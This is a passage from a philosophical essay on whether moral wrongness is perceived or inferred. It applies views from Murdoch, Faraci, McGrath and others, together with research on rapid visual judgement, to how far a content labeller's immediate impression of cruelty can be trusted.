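Failing to see value also differs from failing to see colour. A colour-blind man generally knows that he can't see red, and will explain this if asked. But a man who can't see that an act is good will probably say that it isn't good, just as someone who misses the sadness in a face will probably say that the face isn't sad. Such a person usually has nothing wrong with his eyes, and may notice sadness or injustice in other cases. He could also fail to hear sadness, since people can hear it as well as see it.

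Finally, we can describe good conditions for judging colour without mentioning any particular colour. Crispin Wright suggests outdoor light, out of shadow, around noon on a cloudy summer's day. We have no comparable description for seeing sadness or cruelty. We can only say, unhelpfully, that good conditions are those in which suitable observers see these things as they are. If De Mesel is right about this, even a perceptualist can't check labels of "cruel" by testing the labellers' eyesight and improving the lighting.

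De Mesel argues that critics can't refute the view that moral perception is real perception merely by attacking the comparison with colour. He doesn't claim to have shown that the view is true. His argument seems right, but inferentialists can reply that we also infer sadness from a face, very quickly and with long practice, so the comparison with emotion gives them no reason to give up their position.

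### Can someone see the wrong aspect?

Seeing a white lemon as yellow is inaccurate, but it is much less clear what would make seeing the duck-rabbit as a duck inaccurate. Dinishak thinks seeing an aspect is "in-between" in this respect.

When someone sees one thing as another, accuracy sometimes hardly matters. A child who sees a banana as a telephone doesn't think that it is one. Someone who mistakes a bird for a plane, by contrast, would say "It's a plane!" and not that he sees it *as* a plane. But a drawing limits what people can see in it. If someone claimed to see the duck-rabbit as a skunk, we would want to know which lines were the tail. The artist's intention may set another limit. If he meant to draw both a duck and a rabbit, a viewer who sees either is partly right, and a viewer who sees a ladybird is wrong.

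Dinishak adds that seeing an aspect can be better or worse in ways unrelated to accuracy. For example, if you apologise to a friend and her smile could be generous or sceptical, seeing it as generous may help the friendship. Dinishak says that seeing it this way may be called for whether or not the smile is generous. She also describes a stranger whose smile shows a subtle, joyful sadness that one observer sees and another misses. The first observer is right, but may be unable to point to anything that would settle the matter. At best she can offer a hint that helps the other observer see it.

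The stranger's smile seems the better model for moral judgements. Someone who calls a message cruel usually means that anyone who finds it friendly has missed something, not that cruel is one of several permissible readings. De Mesel agrees that there is something to get right, and in his view a person who sees a happy face as sad has made a mistake. An auditor needs this standard too, because a generous reading of a threat may avoid conflict without making the threat any less real. But if Dinishak is right about the smile, a labeller may recognise something real and still be unable to prove it to a colleague who hasn't recognised it.

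### Looking again

In *The Idea of Perfection*, the first essay in *The Sovereignty of Good*, Iris Murdoch describes how a person might correct such an impression. A mother, M, thinks that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, sometimes rude and always "tiresomely juvenile". M behaves beautifully throughout and never shows what she thinks. Later she tells herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually D comes to seem refreshingly simple instead of vulgar, and spontaneous instead of undignified. Murdoch suggests imagining that D has emigrated or died, so that the whole change must take place in M's mind.

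*Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension* (Ratajczyk, 2023) reports Christopher Cordner's view that M comes to see D's same manners in a different light, much as someone can see the same lines first as a duck and then as a rabbit. Cordner rejects the reading that M notices things about D she had missed, since M doesn't find new details or even search for them. Ratajczyk thinks this change depends largely on imagination, because M grasps D as a particular person rather than listing her qualities.

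Murdoch believes that M now sees D more truly. M has a reason to distrust her first impression, since snobbery and jealousy would have made D seem vulgar whatever D was like. But this doesn't show that her second impression is right. A mother who badly wants to get on with her son's wife might talk herself into finding rudeness refreshing. Murdoch knows that wishes can distort what we see, and she distinguishes self-serving fantasy from truth-seeking imagination, but M may not be able to tell which she is using.

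It is also unclear how much of this is looking. If D is dead, M can only remember her and think about her. This fits Väyrynen's observation that people usually check moral impressions as they would check an inference. Murdoch's example shows that a moral impression can change without any new observation. This is a problem for anyone who thinks such impressions work just like seeing colours, but much less of a problem for inferentialists.

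### Attention without wrongness

Jonna Vance and Preston Werner's *Attentional Moral Perception* (2022) proposes a more modest role for perception. It distinguishes "contentful" moral perception, which perceptualists defend, from "attentional" moral perception. The attentional kind requires only that our perceptual attention tends to go to morally relevant features, and that changes in these patterns of attention can change our moral judgements. Suppose a car drives through a red light and hits a pedestrian. The colour of the light matters morally, and a witness's attention may go straight to it even if she doesn't see wrongness.

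Vance and Werner think this explains what sensitive people are good at. In an example from Lawrence Blum, two people are sitting in a subway car, and only one notices that a woman standing nearby is uncomfortable. The one who notices is also less likely to be mistaken about how the woman feels. Vance and Werner also think that attention picks out part of a crowded scene as a situation that calls for moral judgement at all. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, accepts all three claims. He supports the claim about accuracy with a standard experiment in which an arrow directs people's attention to part of a screen, and they report what appears there more accurately than what appears elsewhere.

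The evidence that moral features attract specifically *perceptual* attention is weaker. Vance and Werner cite a 2011 experiment in which Anderson and colleagues showed each of a participant's eyes a different picture, so that the participant saw the two pictures alternately. Faces with neutral expressions stayed visible for longer if participants had earlier read that the person pictured had done something bad, such as stealing or lying. Toribio (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, replies that people attend to and remember negative information of all kinds better than positive information, so memory may explain most of the effect. She doesn't know of any experiment that has repeated the test with negative information that isn't about anyone's behaviour. If faces paired with such information also stayed visible for longer, the original result would be little evidence about morality.

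Toribio allows that attention may matter. She points out that a red light attracts a witness's attention in the right way only because the witness knows what red lights mean. Attention guided by so much knowledge is between perception and thought, and an inferentialist could accept it as the way we gather the premises for a moral conclusion.

### What emotion adds

Hutton argues that a person may attend to everything morally relevant in front of her and still need a way to take the most important step, from what she notices to the judgement that the act is wrong. Some of what matters also isn't in front of her. A politician's remark may contain a dog whistle, a phrase that sounds innocent to most people but carries a racist message to some. To judge the remark, a listener has to know how people have used the phrase.

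Hutton's other objection concerns people whose experience overturns their moral beliefs. As a young man, Leo Tolstoy believed that executions could be justified because they served human progress. Then he watched one in Paris, and when he saw the head part from the body and heard it thump into the box, he understood "not just with my intellect but with my whole being" that no theory of progress could justify it. Hutton says better attention can't explain this change. Tolstoy already knew that guillotines cut off heads, and the thump would have been a weak objection if a friend had mentioned it in an argument about capital punishment. Someone who still held Tolstoy's theory while attending closely to the execution should have concluded that this death also served progress.

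Hutton argues that Tolstoy felt horror, and that the horror itself presented the execution as wrong. Emotions can present something as wrong even when the person believes otherwise. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty at the thought of turning in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, although he sincerely believes he should turn him in. Emotions draw on memory, imagination and background knowledge as well as the senses, so they can respond to a dog whistle. Emotions also direct attention. In one of Hutton's examples, a woman begins to get angry at an insult, looks more closely, notices the speaker's wry smile, and calms down because she realises he was teasing.

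Tolstoy's conversion is awkward for Väyrynen, who holds that moral emotions are shaped by moral beliefs the person already has. He could reply that Tolstoy had always believed, despite his theory, that it is terrible to kill a helpless man, and that the execution made him aware of this belief. This reply is plausible but hard to test, because we could say the same about almost anyone who changes their mind because of an experience.

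Hutton's own account has a different weakness. He claims only that *virtuous* people tend to feel emotions that fit the situation, and he accepts that others learn to feel disgust at harmless things. He thinks a person can still gain moral knowledge from somewhat unreliable emotions if she is good at noticing when something counts against them. But two labellers with opposite feelings about a message will each feel that theirs fits, and we can't tell from the feelings alone which of them is right.

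### Prejudice and what it hides

Yuan and Lariguet hold that in moral cases we perceive aspects, which depend on how an act relates to other things, and that attention and practical skill determine which aspects we see. If you put the duck-rabbit on a page full of rabbits, most people will see a rabbit. A trained musician sees patterns in a score that a beginner misses, and Yuan and Lariguet suggest that a person with moral training similarly sees the embarrassment in a conversation and changes the subject without first forming a judgement about it. They think this avoids the objections to perceiving moral properties, since it doesn't require cruelty to be a feature of the act with its own look.

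Yuan and Lariguet's account of moral failure starts from Toribio's work on prejudice. She thinks prejudice consists partly in having information arranged so that facts about someone's race, sex or age come to mind too easily and more important facts don't. A man who sincerely believes in equality may compliment a foreign colleague on her English every time they meet and never notice anything wrong with it. Yuan and Lariguet describe him as blind to a moral aspect of what he does. They say the same of Harman's hoodlums, if they see only fun in burning the cat. We could ask the hoodlums to imagine that the cat was their own pet, much as we might point to the rabbit's ears.

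"Blindness" captures why the man doesn't notice that he is missing anything, but it fits other prejudices less well. Ratajczyk discusses a British newspaper columnist who wrote that migrants were "like cockroaches". She failed to see people in danger, and she also vividly saw them as something else. M's snobbery likewise made her see D as vulgar. A prejudiced person may therefore see an aspect that she would be better off not seeing, and looking harder could make it more vivid.

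### Two retirement cards

Suppose a woman is reading a retirement card for Martin, a colleague with a severe stammer. Someone has written: "We've booked the room until midnight, so there'll be time for Martin's speech." She takes this for the usual joke about retirement speeches. A month later Helen retires, and the same person writes the same line on her card, with her name in place of Martin's. The woman laughs, because everyone knows Helen can't stop talking. Then she realises that Martin's speech would have taken until midnight because of his stammer, and the joke on his card strikes her as cruel.

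She knew about the stammer all along, and the words on Martin's card haven't changed. Yuan and Lariguet would say that she sees a new aspect of the joke because she now sees it in relation to the other joke. De Mesel could add that the cruelty was already visible, and that a friend might have helped her see it by telling her to try reading the card as Martin would. On Werner's earlier view, her distress may have changed her experience of the card so that the joke now appears bad to her. Murdoch would ask whether she had ever given Martin much thought, and whether she now sees him more justly.

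Vance and Werner would say her attention has shifted to what makes the moral difference. But the stammer isn't on the card, so she can look at Martin's name but has to remember the rest. Hutton can explain this more easily, because the emotion that makes her wince draws on both what she remembers and what she reads. Väyrynen would say she had all the premises a month ago and has only now put them together.

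Väyrynen's explanation works well here, since the woman who read the card could easily write down her reasoning. The joke depends on there being a reason for the speech to be long, and in Martin's case the obvious reason is his stammer. But suppose a colleague had explained this when she first read the card, and she had agreed, without feeling anything, that the joke was cruel. She might still have been shaken when its cruelty struck her a month later. Wittgenstein's remarks help describe that difference, which Väyrynen would attribute to emotion. A label wouldn't record it, because she would have called the joke cruel both times.

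The comparison could also mislead her. If Dinishak is right that an author's intention can limit how we should see a work, it matters why the joke's author wrote the same line twice. Perhaps he writes it on every retirement card and never thought about Martin's stammer. In that case, Helen's card made the joke look cruel but is also evidence that he didn't mean it cruelly, although the joke may still have hurt Martin.

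## When is an immediate moral impression good evidence?

A labeller marks a photograph "cruel". It shows four people throwing eggs and flour at a teenage boy at a school gate. When her supervisor asks why, she says that it just looks cruel. She may be right, or it may be the boy's birthday and his friends may be celebrating it this way. Whether she saw the cruelty or inferred it, she and her supervisor still have to decide how far to trust her impression.

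### "It just looks cruel"

On Pryor's view, if the labeller's experience presents the scene as cruel, she has some justification for believing that it is, even if she can't give an argument for it. Pryor distinguishes having justification for a belief from being able to defend it. He borrows a comparison from Audi, who says that a small child can have a good character without being able to defend it against attack. Haddock, in *A Dilemma for Dogmatism*, objects that people can't intelligibly treat the fact that something seems so to them as what justifies their belief. But Pryor doesn't require the labeller to cite her experience as evidence, because he thinks having it is enough.

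She could lose this justification by learning something that counts against it. She might find a comment in which the boy thanks his friends for the best birthday of his life. She might learn that bullies and friends at this school throw the same things, so nobody could tell them apart by looking. She might realise that her judgement is failing, because after nine hours of labelling everything has begun to look cruel. Or she might suspect that the photograph struck her as it did because she had just watched a violent video. Pryor allows for all these kinds of defeating evidence.

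Pryor also limits his claim to what he calls perceptually basic propositions, which we don't seem to perceive by perceiving something else. "There is a light ahead" is probably basic, but "there is a policeman ahead" is not, because we see this partly by seeing a figure in a blue coat and partly by knowing how policemen dress. Pryor takes no official stand on which other propositions are basic, but he suggests that training might let someone simply see a painting as expressionist. A perceptualist could say the same of cruelty, while an inferentialist would compare recognizing cruelty to recognizing the policeman.

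In another of Pryor's examples, he glances at his gas gauge, which reads "E", and at once believes that he is out of gas. His justification depends on the gauge's reading and on what he knows about gauges. The labeller's supervisor is like this driver. Even if the labeller's justification is immediate, the supervisor hasn't had her experience. He has a form with "cruel" ticked, which is evidence about the photograph only if her ticks usually go with cruelty. Pryor believes, though he doesn't try to prove it, that our experiences would justify our beliefs however unreliable they were. That may be true of the labeller's belief, but the supervisor can't rely on her ticks if she is unreliable, just as a driver can't rely on a broken gauge.

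### Seeing anger in a scowl

In *A Hard Look at Moral Perception*, Faraci argues that when we perceive one thing through an experience of another, we gain knowledge only if we already know of some relation between the two. Faraci calls this principle Mediation. For example, when a bus cuts off Norm and Vera's car, Vera scowls and Norm sees that she is angry. He must be going by her face and behaviour. If he had no idea that scowls had anything to do with anger, her scowl couldn't give him knowledge that she was angry.

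Faraci states this as a condition on knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates it as a condition on justification, which is a stronger claim. Pryor could accept much of even the stronger claim, because if Norm sees the anger only by seeing the scowl, the anger isn't perceptually basic for him. This is a problem for perceptualists who, like Audi, think we see wrongness by seeing the features that make an act wrong. On their view, wrongness seems not to be perceptually basic, which makes it more like the policeman than the light ahead, so they can't simply use Pryor's account to explain how seeing wrongness justifies a belief.

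In the moral case, the background knowledge would have to connect ordinary features with moral ones. Faraci calls these connections moral bridge principles. One example is that burning an animal for fun is wrong. He argues that we can't learn all of these principles by perception. We can learn from experience that a certain smell in the air means rain, because we can notice the smell and the rain separately. To learn in this way that burning an animal for fun is wrong, we would have to notice the burning and the wrongness separately. But if we perceive wrongness only through other features, such as suffering, we must already know that causing suffering is wrong. If we learnt that by perception too, we needed another principle to do so, and at some point we must rely on a principle that we know in some other way.

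### The fake cat

Faraci's argument assumes that moral impressions always depend on experiences of non-moral features. He supports this with a thought experiment in which Norm claims to be telepathic. We could test him by arranging for a bus to cut off Norm and Vera and asking Vera, a very good actor, to scowl and shout without being angry. If Norm still sees anger, he was probably relying on her behaviour all along.

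A similar test for Harman's onlooker would remove the wrongness and see whether his impression changed. In reply to Harman, the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon proposed a version in which the children pet the cat, and the onlooker doesn't think they are doing anything wrong. But this changes what he sees as well as whether it is wrong, so we can't tell which he is responding to. Faraci instead removes the wrongness but keeps the appearance, by replacing the cat with a convincing animatronic one and the fire with a hologram. The scene would surely still look wrong to the onlooker. It would be incredible if he could tell that the cat was fake by noticing that the wrongness was missing.

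Nobody has run this experiment, but it is hard to believe the result would be different. If so, the impression of wrongness follows the descriptive features a person thinks she sees. An egg-throwing staged with willing actors, or an AI-generated image of one, can give our labeller the same impression as real bullying. She may get no impression at all when someone bullies the boy by quietly leaving him out of everything.

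The test doesn't show that the onlooker infers the wrongness. A motorcyclist in a convincing bus costume would fool Vera, yet Faraci grants that she perceives buses without relying on any background principle. He suggests that for her, an experience of a bus may just be an experience of certain shapes and colours. He doubts that moral experience works this way, because Werner's Pathos sees everything the children do to the cat, yet it doesn't seem wrong to him. But Faraci admits that his reasons may not be decisive and that philosophers who think moral truths follow from the meanings of moral words may be able to resist them. Audi could also accept the test's result, since he already thinks we see a wrong by seeing its grounds.

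### Skill without principles

Werner replied that Mediation is too demanding. He can easily tell a piano from an acoustic guitar by ear, but he can't explain the difference in tone, and he says he has no beliefs about how he does it. His auditory system contains information that reliably takes him from the sound to the instrument, and that seems to be enough for knowledge. Perhaps a person's perceptual system could also take her reliably from seeing a cat being burned to recognizing that this is wrong, without her believing any moral principle.

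Faraci, in *Moral Perception and the Reliability Challenge* (2019), grants that Werner may well be right, but argues that the same problem then arises for the perceptual system. Suppose Sam believes that burning cats is wrong and applies this principle to the cat in front of him. Diane has no such belief, but her perceptual system makes the same inference for her. Suppose also that both respond this way merely because of their culture, and that this origin prevents Sam from knowing that the act is wrong. Then Diane can't know it either, since it would be strange if she knew and he didn't just because her inference took place where she couldn't notice it.

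So both still need some reason to think their responses are reliable. This is fairly easy to provide for chairs. Werner suggests that we learn to recognise them gradually, as experience reinforces some of our perceptions and undermines others. For example, a child who tries to sit on a cardboard chair soon learns that it isn't a real one. Faraci thinks most realists, who believe there are moral facts for us to get right, have no comparable explanation for wrongness, because the experiences that would correct a mistaken impression would themselves have to be moral ones. Werner mentions that emotions can present things as attractive or aversive, and that we may have evolved to perceive things this way. But critics often cite the emotional and evolutionary origins of moral judgements as reasons to distrust them.

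In *The Mystery of Moral Perception*, Crow (2014) turns the causal objection into a similar problem about reliability. If moral facts have no effects, as Crow takes non-naturalists to believe, they can't cause our beliefs about them to be reliable, and calling those beliefs perceptual doesn't solve the problem.

Sarah McGrath thinks we can perceive that an act is wrong without any moral content in our experience, and that whether the resulting belief is justified depends only on reliability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that training enables a person's perceptual system to pick out what matters, such as the whimper of a kicked dog. If the system then reliably tracks the moral facts, the person's moral beliefs are justified, whether or not they know how the system works. Philosophers call such a view externalist because what justifies the belief may be something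 the believer is unaware of.

The encyclopedia describes the account as Bayesian, which means roughly that observations raise or lower the probability of a moral belief according to how well they fit it. Suppose a man's foot hits a dog in a crowded street, and you think there is a one in five chance that he meant it. Then he laughs. If a man who kicked the dog on purpose is four times as likely to laugh as one who tripped over it, the chance that he meant it rises to one in two. A trained observer doesn't need to do this calculation, but her confidence should change as if she had. She will judge wrongly if she was trained to treat laughter as a much stronger sign of cruelty than it is, or to think that kicking dogs for fun isn't cruel.

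An earlier example of McGrath's, discussed in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception*, shows the appeal of this view. Alice believes homosexuality is wrong because she thinks the scriptures say so. Then she gets to know Bob and Chuck, the couple next door, and gradually comes to believe there is nothing wrong with their relationship. She doesn't infer this from their being faithful or considerate, because by her own principles that wouldn't be enough. Faraci replies that she would have changed her mind in the same way if Bob and Chuck had secretly been straight actors preparing for a play. This shows that Alice's new impression depends on what she has seen of their life together. McGrath can accept that, because she denies only that Alice needed a principle to get from what she saw to her new impression.

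But training can also produce the opposite impression. Imagine that Alice has a brother who grew up with no objection to such couples, moves to a town where everyone despises them, and gradually comes to see their relationships as wrong. He could describe his change of mind much as Alice describes hers. If McGrath is right, at most one of them has been trained to track the moral facts, but neither can tell which one from the immediacy of the impression alone.

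### An impression that confirms itself

Susanna Siegel describes how an experience can seem to support a belief without testing it. When Jill's fear makes Jack's face look angry, she takes the look as evidence that her fear was justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel case of prejudice. A man believes that anyone in a hoodie is carrying a knife, so when someone in a hoodie takes out a phone, he sees a knife and seems to have proof of his belief. Siegel worries that an experience produced this way gives the belief less support, or none. Philosophers call this epistemic downgrade.

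Followers of Pryor can reply with his suggestion that background beliefs may influence experience the way sunglasses do. Sunglasses affect what you see, but wearing them doesn't justify your beliefs about what you see or make those beliefs unjustified. According to the encyclopedia, defenders of moral perception could use this reply, but none has done so in print.

The comparison with sunglasses seems to understate the problem with Jill's perception. Sunglasses darken friendly and angry faces alike, but she could still tell them apart. If her fear makes Jack look angry whatever his mood, he is just as likely to look angry to her when he is calm as when he is furious, so his angry look shouldn't change the odds that he is angry. Pryor may still be right that Jill isn't being unreasonable, since she doesn't know her fear has this effect. But nobody who did know would treat her report as evidence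 of Jack's mood.

The same thing could happen to the labeller if she thinks teenagers are vicious. One of the boys throwing eggs is grinning, and to her the grin looks like a sneer. She marks the photograph "cruel" and becomes a little surer about teenagers. After a few hundred photographs she has a great deal of evidence for her opinion, all of which she has supplied herself. (Whether real labellers have biases of this kind is something researchers can measure.)

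Inferentialists face this problem too, even if they are right that her belief doesn't change what she sees. Perhaps she sees an ordinary grin and quickly infers that a teenager who grins like that is enjoying someone's pain. If she then counts this conclusion as further evidence that teenagers are vicious, she is still arguing in a circle. In either case, she needs some way to find out why the boy was grinning.

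### When to trust an expert's intuition

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people whose work depends on quick judgement. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong, while Gary Klein studied experienced professionals, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions often served them well. They expected to disagree about when to trust intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they report that they mostly agreed. They adopt Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is simply recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back what the expert has learnt.

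This account implies two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that are connected regularly enough with what the person is judging. And the person must have had enough practice and good feedback to learn these cues. A building about to collapse in a fire very probably gives early signs, and an experienced commander can learn them. A stock trader is worse off, because if public information showed which way a price was going to move, the price would already reflect it.

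Neither condition requires experts to know what cues they are using. Klein's colleagues studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how. By asking them in detail about particular babies, the researchers identified a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. So our labeller's impression could still be good evidence even if she can say only "it looks cruel".

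Her confidence isn't a reason to believe her, either. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he was getting to know each candidate and could predict how well the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill. They recommend looking at the environment and at the person's history of learning about it.

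Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often had a feeling that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by touching their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and they soon developed it. He had plenty of practice and his predictions kept coming true, but he was causing the infections himself.

### What a labeller finds out

A radiologist who reads mammograms meets both conditions fairly well. Tumours affect how breast tissue looks in an X-ray, and when she reports a suspicious patch, a biopsy can show whether it was cancer. But she may learn a biopsy result within weeks and hear about a tumour she missed only years later, or never. A hospital that wants to know how accurate she is must therefore also follow up the women she cleared.

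The labeller may have useful cues too. The boy's face could show whether he is enjoying himself, and it could matter whether anyone is helping him clean up. But when she ticks "cruel", the next photograph appears, and nobody tells her that it was his birthday. After ten thousand photographs she will be faster and probably more confident, but she may be no better at telling bullying from celebration.

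Her employer might score her against other labellers, or against answers a manager chose in advance, but this feedback teaches her to predict what they would say. If they all mistake birthdays for bullying, she will learn to do the same. And if the platform removes every post she marks as harmful, it may never find out which of them would have done no harm. Someone who measures the harm she has prevented by counting removals is reasoning like the physician.

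Even a good record would support only some of a labeller's labels. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their work and not others. Auditors, for instance, may judge unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud much less well. A labeller might be good at telling bullying from horseplay but poor at spotting a manipulative apology, and a single score for all her work would hide the difference.

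To compile a useful record, the employer could trace a sample of the photographs and ask the people in them what was going on. The sample would have to include some that the labeller marked as harmless, just as the hospital follows up the women whose scans looked clear. This would show whether it was the boy's birthday and whether he wanted to be covered in flour, but it wouldn't always settle whether the act was cruel. Suppose he hated it but laughed along to keep his friends, who never thought to ask. Someone then has to judge whether the act was cruel, and that person may have the same blind spots as the labeller. A biopsy gives the radiologist an answer that doesn't depend on how anyone reads an X-ray, but any test for cruelty seems to depend on someone's moral judgement, so Faraci's regress arises in practice too.

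The employer can still learn a lot, because many mistaken labels will come from mistakes about what happened. It does not need to decide whether the labeller perceives cruelty or infers it. If she perceives it, the employer needs to know how often she does so where there is none. If she infers it, perhaps from an unspoken assumption that people who throw eggs at someone mean to humiliate him, the employer needs to know how often that assumption is true. Either way, finding out would mean tracing the same photographs and talking to the same boys.

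## How much of a harmful scene can people take in at a glance?

The labeller could look at the egg-throwing photograph for as long as she liked. Psychologists have also shown people pictures for less than a tenth of a second and then asked what was happening. That is too short for the eyes to move from one part of a picture to another, so viewers get only a single look. If viewers could spot wrongdoing under these conditions, perceptualists might seem to have the kind of evidence they need.

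### Who did what to whom

Psychologists call the person who does something in an event the agent, and the person it is done to the patient. "The girl pushed the boy" and "the boy pushed the girl" describe the same kind of event with these roles reversed, and anyone deciding whom to blame needs to know who had which role.

In 2013, Alon Hafri, Anna Papafragou and John Trueswell showed adults photographs of such events for 37 or 73 milliseconds (ms). They followed each photograph with a mask, a meaningless pattern that stops people from inspecting the fading trace of what they saw. According to *Thematic roles*, a review of research on agents and patients, participants answered questions such as "is the boy performing the action?" and did better than chance even at 37 ms. *The Agent Preference in Visual Event Apprehension* adds that they could recognise the type of event, such as kicking, in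 that time.

People can do better than chance and still make many mistakes. *Seeing for speaking* describes a similar experiment in which people saw line drawings for 100 ms and judged whether two figures formed a coherent scene, such as a hunter shooting a buffalo, or faced away from each other. They were right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People also seem to need longer when they have to describe a picture in their own words. In *Actions at a glance* (2025), participants could report something about an action after 60 ms but needed about 100 ms to recognise a particular one, such as doing pottery.

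Hafri, Trueswell and Strickland (2016), in *Extraction of Event Roles From Visual Scenes is Rapid, Automatic*, note that people rely partly on body posture to tell agents from patients. For example, a person with an outstretched arm is often the agent. But this is only a surface cue, and someone fending off an attacker may also stretch out her arms.

A viewer who sees a picture for 37 ms before a mask replaces it can keep working out what it showed until she answers. Hafri and his colleagues therefore tested whether people register roles when nobody asks about them. They gave 24 people about 1,600 trials each, using 40 photographs of a man and a woman in ten kinds of event, including punching, kicking, feeding and brushing. Half of the participants only had to press a button to indicate which side of the screen the man was on, and the other half did the same for the woman.

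Participants took 386 ms on average when the person they were looking for had changed roles since the previous photograph, and 380 ms when that person had kept the same role. The difference was only 6 ms, but 21 of the 24 participants showed it. The experimenters had occasionally asked which action had just appeared, which might have made people think about actions, so they repeated the experiment with 24 new people, without these questions or any mention of actions in the instructions. The delay shrank to 3 ms, and 17 of the 24 showed it.

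Hafri, Trueswell and Strickland replaced "automatic" in the title with "spontaneous" when they published this line of work in a journal as *Encoding of event roles from visual scenes is rapid, spontaneous* (2018). "Spontaneous" seems the safer word, because the participants registered the roles without being told to but might have been able to stop themselves.

### From roles to wrongs

Someone feeding a man and someone punching him are both agents, so a viewer who knows only each person's role can't tell whether anyone has done wrong. In *Moral Thin-Slicing*, De Freitas and Hafri (2022) propose that the viewer also needs to register how much harm is involved. (Psychologists use "thin-slicing" to mean judging people from a very small sample of their behaviour.) Most earlier research on moral judgement used written stories, which state who did what to whom. De Freitas and Hafri wanted to know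 how quickly people could get this information from a picture and use it to decide who was in the wrong.

Across four studies, people reliably identified moral transgressions in pictures of social interactions shown for less than 100 ms. *Moral Thin-Slicing* (2024), the journal version of this work, reports that these judgements were surprisingly consistent with those people made with unlimited viewing time.

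De Freitas and Hafri explain this by saying that people extract two "atoms" of moral judgement, the roles and the level of harm, independently and then combine them. Suppose the picture shows a woman kicking a man. If you register only the harm, you know that something bad is happening but not who is doing it. If you register only the roles, you know that the woman is doing something to the man, but she might be brushing his hair. You need both to conclude that she is in the wrong. De Freitas and Hafri point out that people might have failed to combine the two, since they sometimes fail to combine different sources of spatial information, for example when getting their bearings in an unfamiliar place.

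The match between quick and slow judgements suggests only that people can get much of the moral information in a simple picture from one look. The working paper calls the quick judgements "surprisingly accurate", but the match doesn't show that they are correct, because people who look for longer still see the same picture. If the boy at the school gate was celebrating his birthday, someone who saw the photograph for a minute could be just as wrong as someone who saw it for 90 ms.

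De Freitas and Hafri think their results count against the view that moral judgement is purely rational inference and that vision contributes little more than colours, objects and their positions. They may be right that vision contributes more, but an inferentialist can accept that we see who is hurting whom and still deny that we see that it is wrong. A dentist who pulls out a tooth acts on her patient and hurts him, but she does nothing wrong. Neither who is acting on whom nor whether it hurts is a moral feature on its own. A viewer who combines the two to condemn the woman who kicked the man could be making the sort of habitual transition in thought that Väyrynen describes, from "she is hurting him" and "people shouldn't hurt each other" to "she is doing wrong".

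A perceptualist might reply that harm is more than pain or injury. *The theory of dyadic morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) defines it as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient. Anyone who could see harm in this sense would be close to seeing a wrong. But this definition already includes the roles of agent and patient, so the two atoms could hardly be independent, and the viewer would also have to see the agent's intention. Even in Schein and Gray's view, condemnation involves a broken norm and negative feelings as well as harm.

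The results fit Audi's mild form of perceptualism better, because people evidently can perceive some of the features that make an act wrong very quickly. But Audi's view also requires a felt sense of wrongness, and correctly identifying who was in the wrong is poor evidence that a person felt it.

Researchers could address the dispute more directly by adapting the task of finding the man or the woman. They could ask people only to find the woman, and make her the agent in every picture. If people slowed down whenever the pictures changed from her kicking a man to her feeding him, they would probably be registering more than roles without being asked to. The researchers would then need pictures that show harm without wrongdoing, such as a nurse giving a painful injection. If people responded to the nurse just as they did to the kicker, they would be registering harm rather than wrongness.

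### Collisions and missing frames

Who we blame for an injury depends partly on who we think caused it. Julian De Freitas and George Alvarez (2018) used visual illusions to change what people saw as the cause. In one experiment, people watched a simple animation of an ambiguous car collision that ended with someone hurt. The experimenters varied other details of the display that had nothing to do with the accident but affect whether one object seems to make another move. People's moral judgements shifted accordingly, and even small changes in the details' timing made a difference.

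This is better evidence that vision contributes to moral judgment than speed alone is, because the viewers had no reason to change their moral opinions and no new facts about the accident. It supports Siegel's view that we can see one thing cause another, but it doesn't show that we see wrongness. If I infer that a driver is to blame because his car hit someone else's, an illusion about which car hit which will change my conclusion, but I will still have reached it by inference.

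People may remember seeing a cause that never appeared on the screen. Strickland and Keil showed adults videos of someone launching or throwing an object, but cut out the moment of contact or release. When the next shot showed the object in flight, seconds later viewers falsely reported that they had seen the missing moment. They didn't make this mistake when irrelevant footage replaced the object's flight, or when the experimenters scrambled the order of the clips.

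Neither experiment used AI-generated video, but they suggest how little a misleading clip needs to contain. An editor could show a man swinging his arm, cut the next half-second, and then show a woman holding her cheek. Many viewers might sincerely say they saw him slap her, even if he was swatting a wasp and she had a toothache. A generated video in which two people collide slightly too early or too late could also make the wrong person seem responsible. Having several labellers watch the slap clip would be a weak safeguard, since they would probably all fill the gap in the same way. Checking frame by frame whether his hand reaches her face would help more.

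### Pictures that nobody asked about

People who know that an experiment is about morality may look for wrongdoing. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic detection of moral information*, avoided this by recording the brain's electrical activity while students did something else. The study used 12 photographs that people had rated as moral and 12 rated as immoral, all showing care or harm. On a scale from 1 to 9, the immoral photographs scored 7.03 for harm on average and the moral ones 1.41. The two sets were about equally arousing.

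Twenty students saw these photographs in the centre of a screen for 300 ms each. In one half of the experiment, they watched a small cross in the middle of the picture and pressed a key when it turned into a line. In the other half, they watched for a house or a forest. Most photographs in a sequence were of one kind, with an occasional one of the other. The researchers looked for a mismatch response, a change in activity at the back of the head when something breaks a pattern.

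One study compared students' brain responses to the same immoral photographs when they were rare and when they were common. Between 100 and 250 ms after a photograph appeared, the response averaged 5.35 microvolts when immoral photographs were rare and 4.87 when they were common. For moral photographs, it averaged 5.05 in both cases. Between 300 and 400 ms, both kinds of photograph produced a mismatch response. The task the students were doing made no difference.

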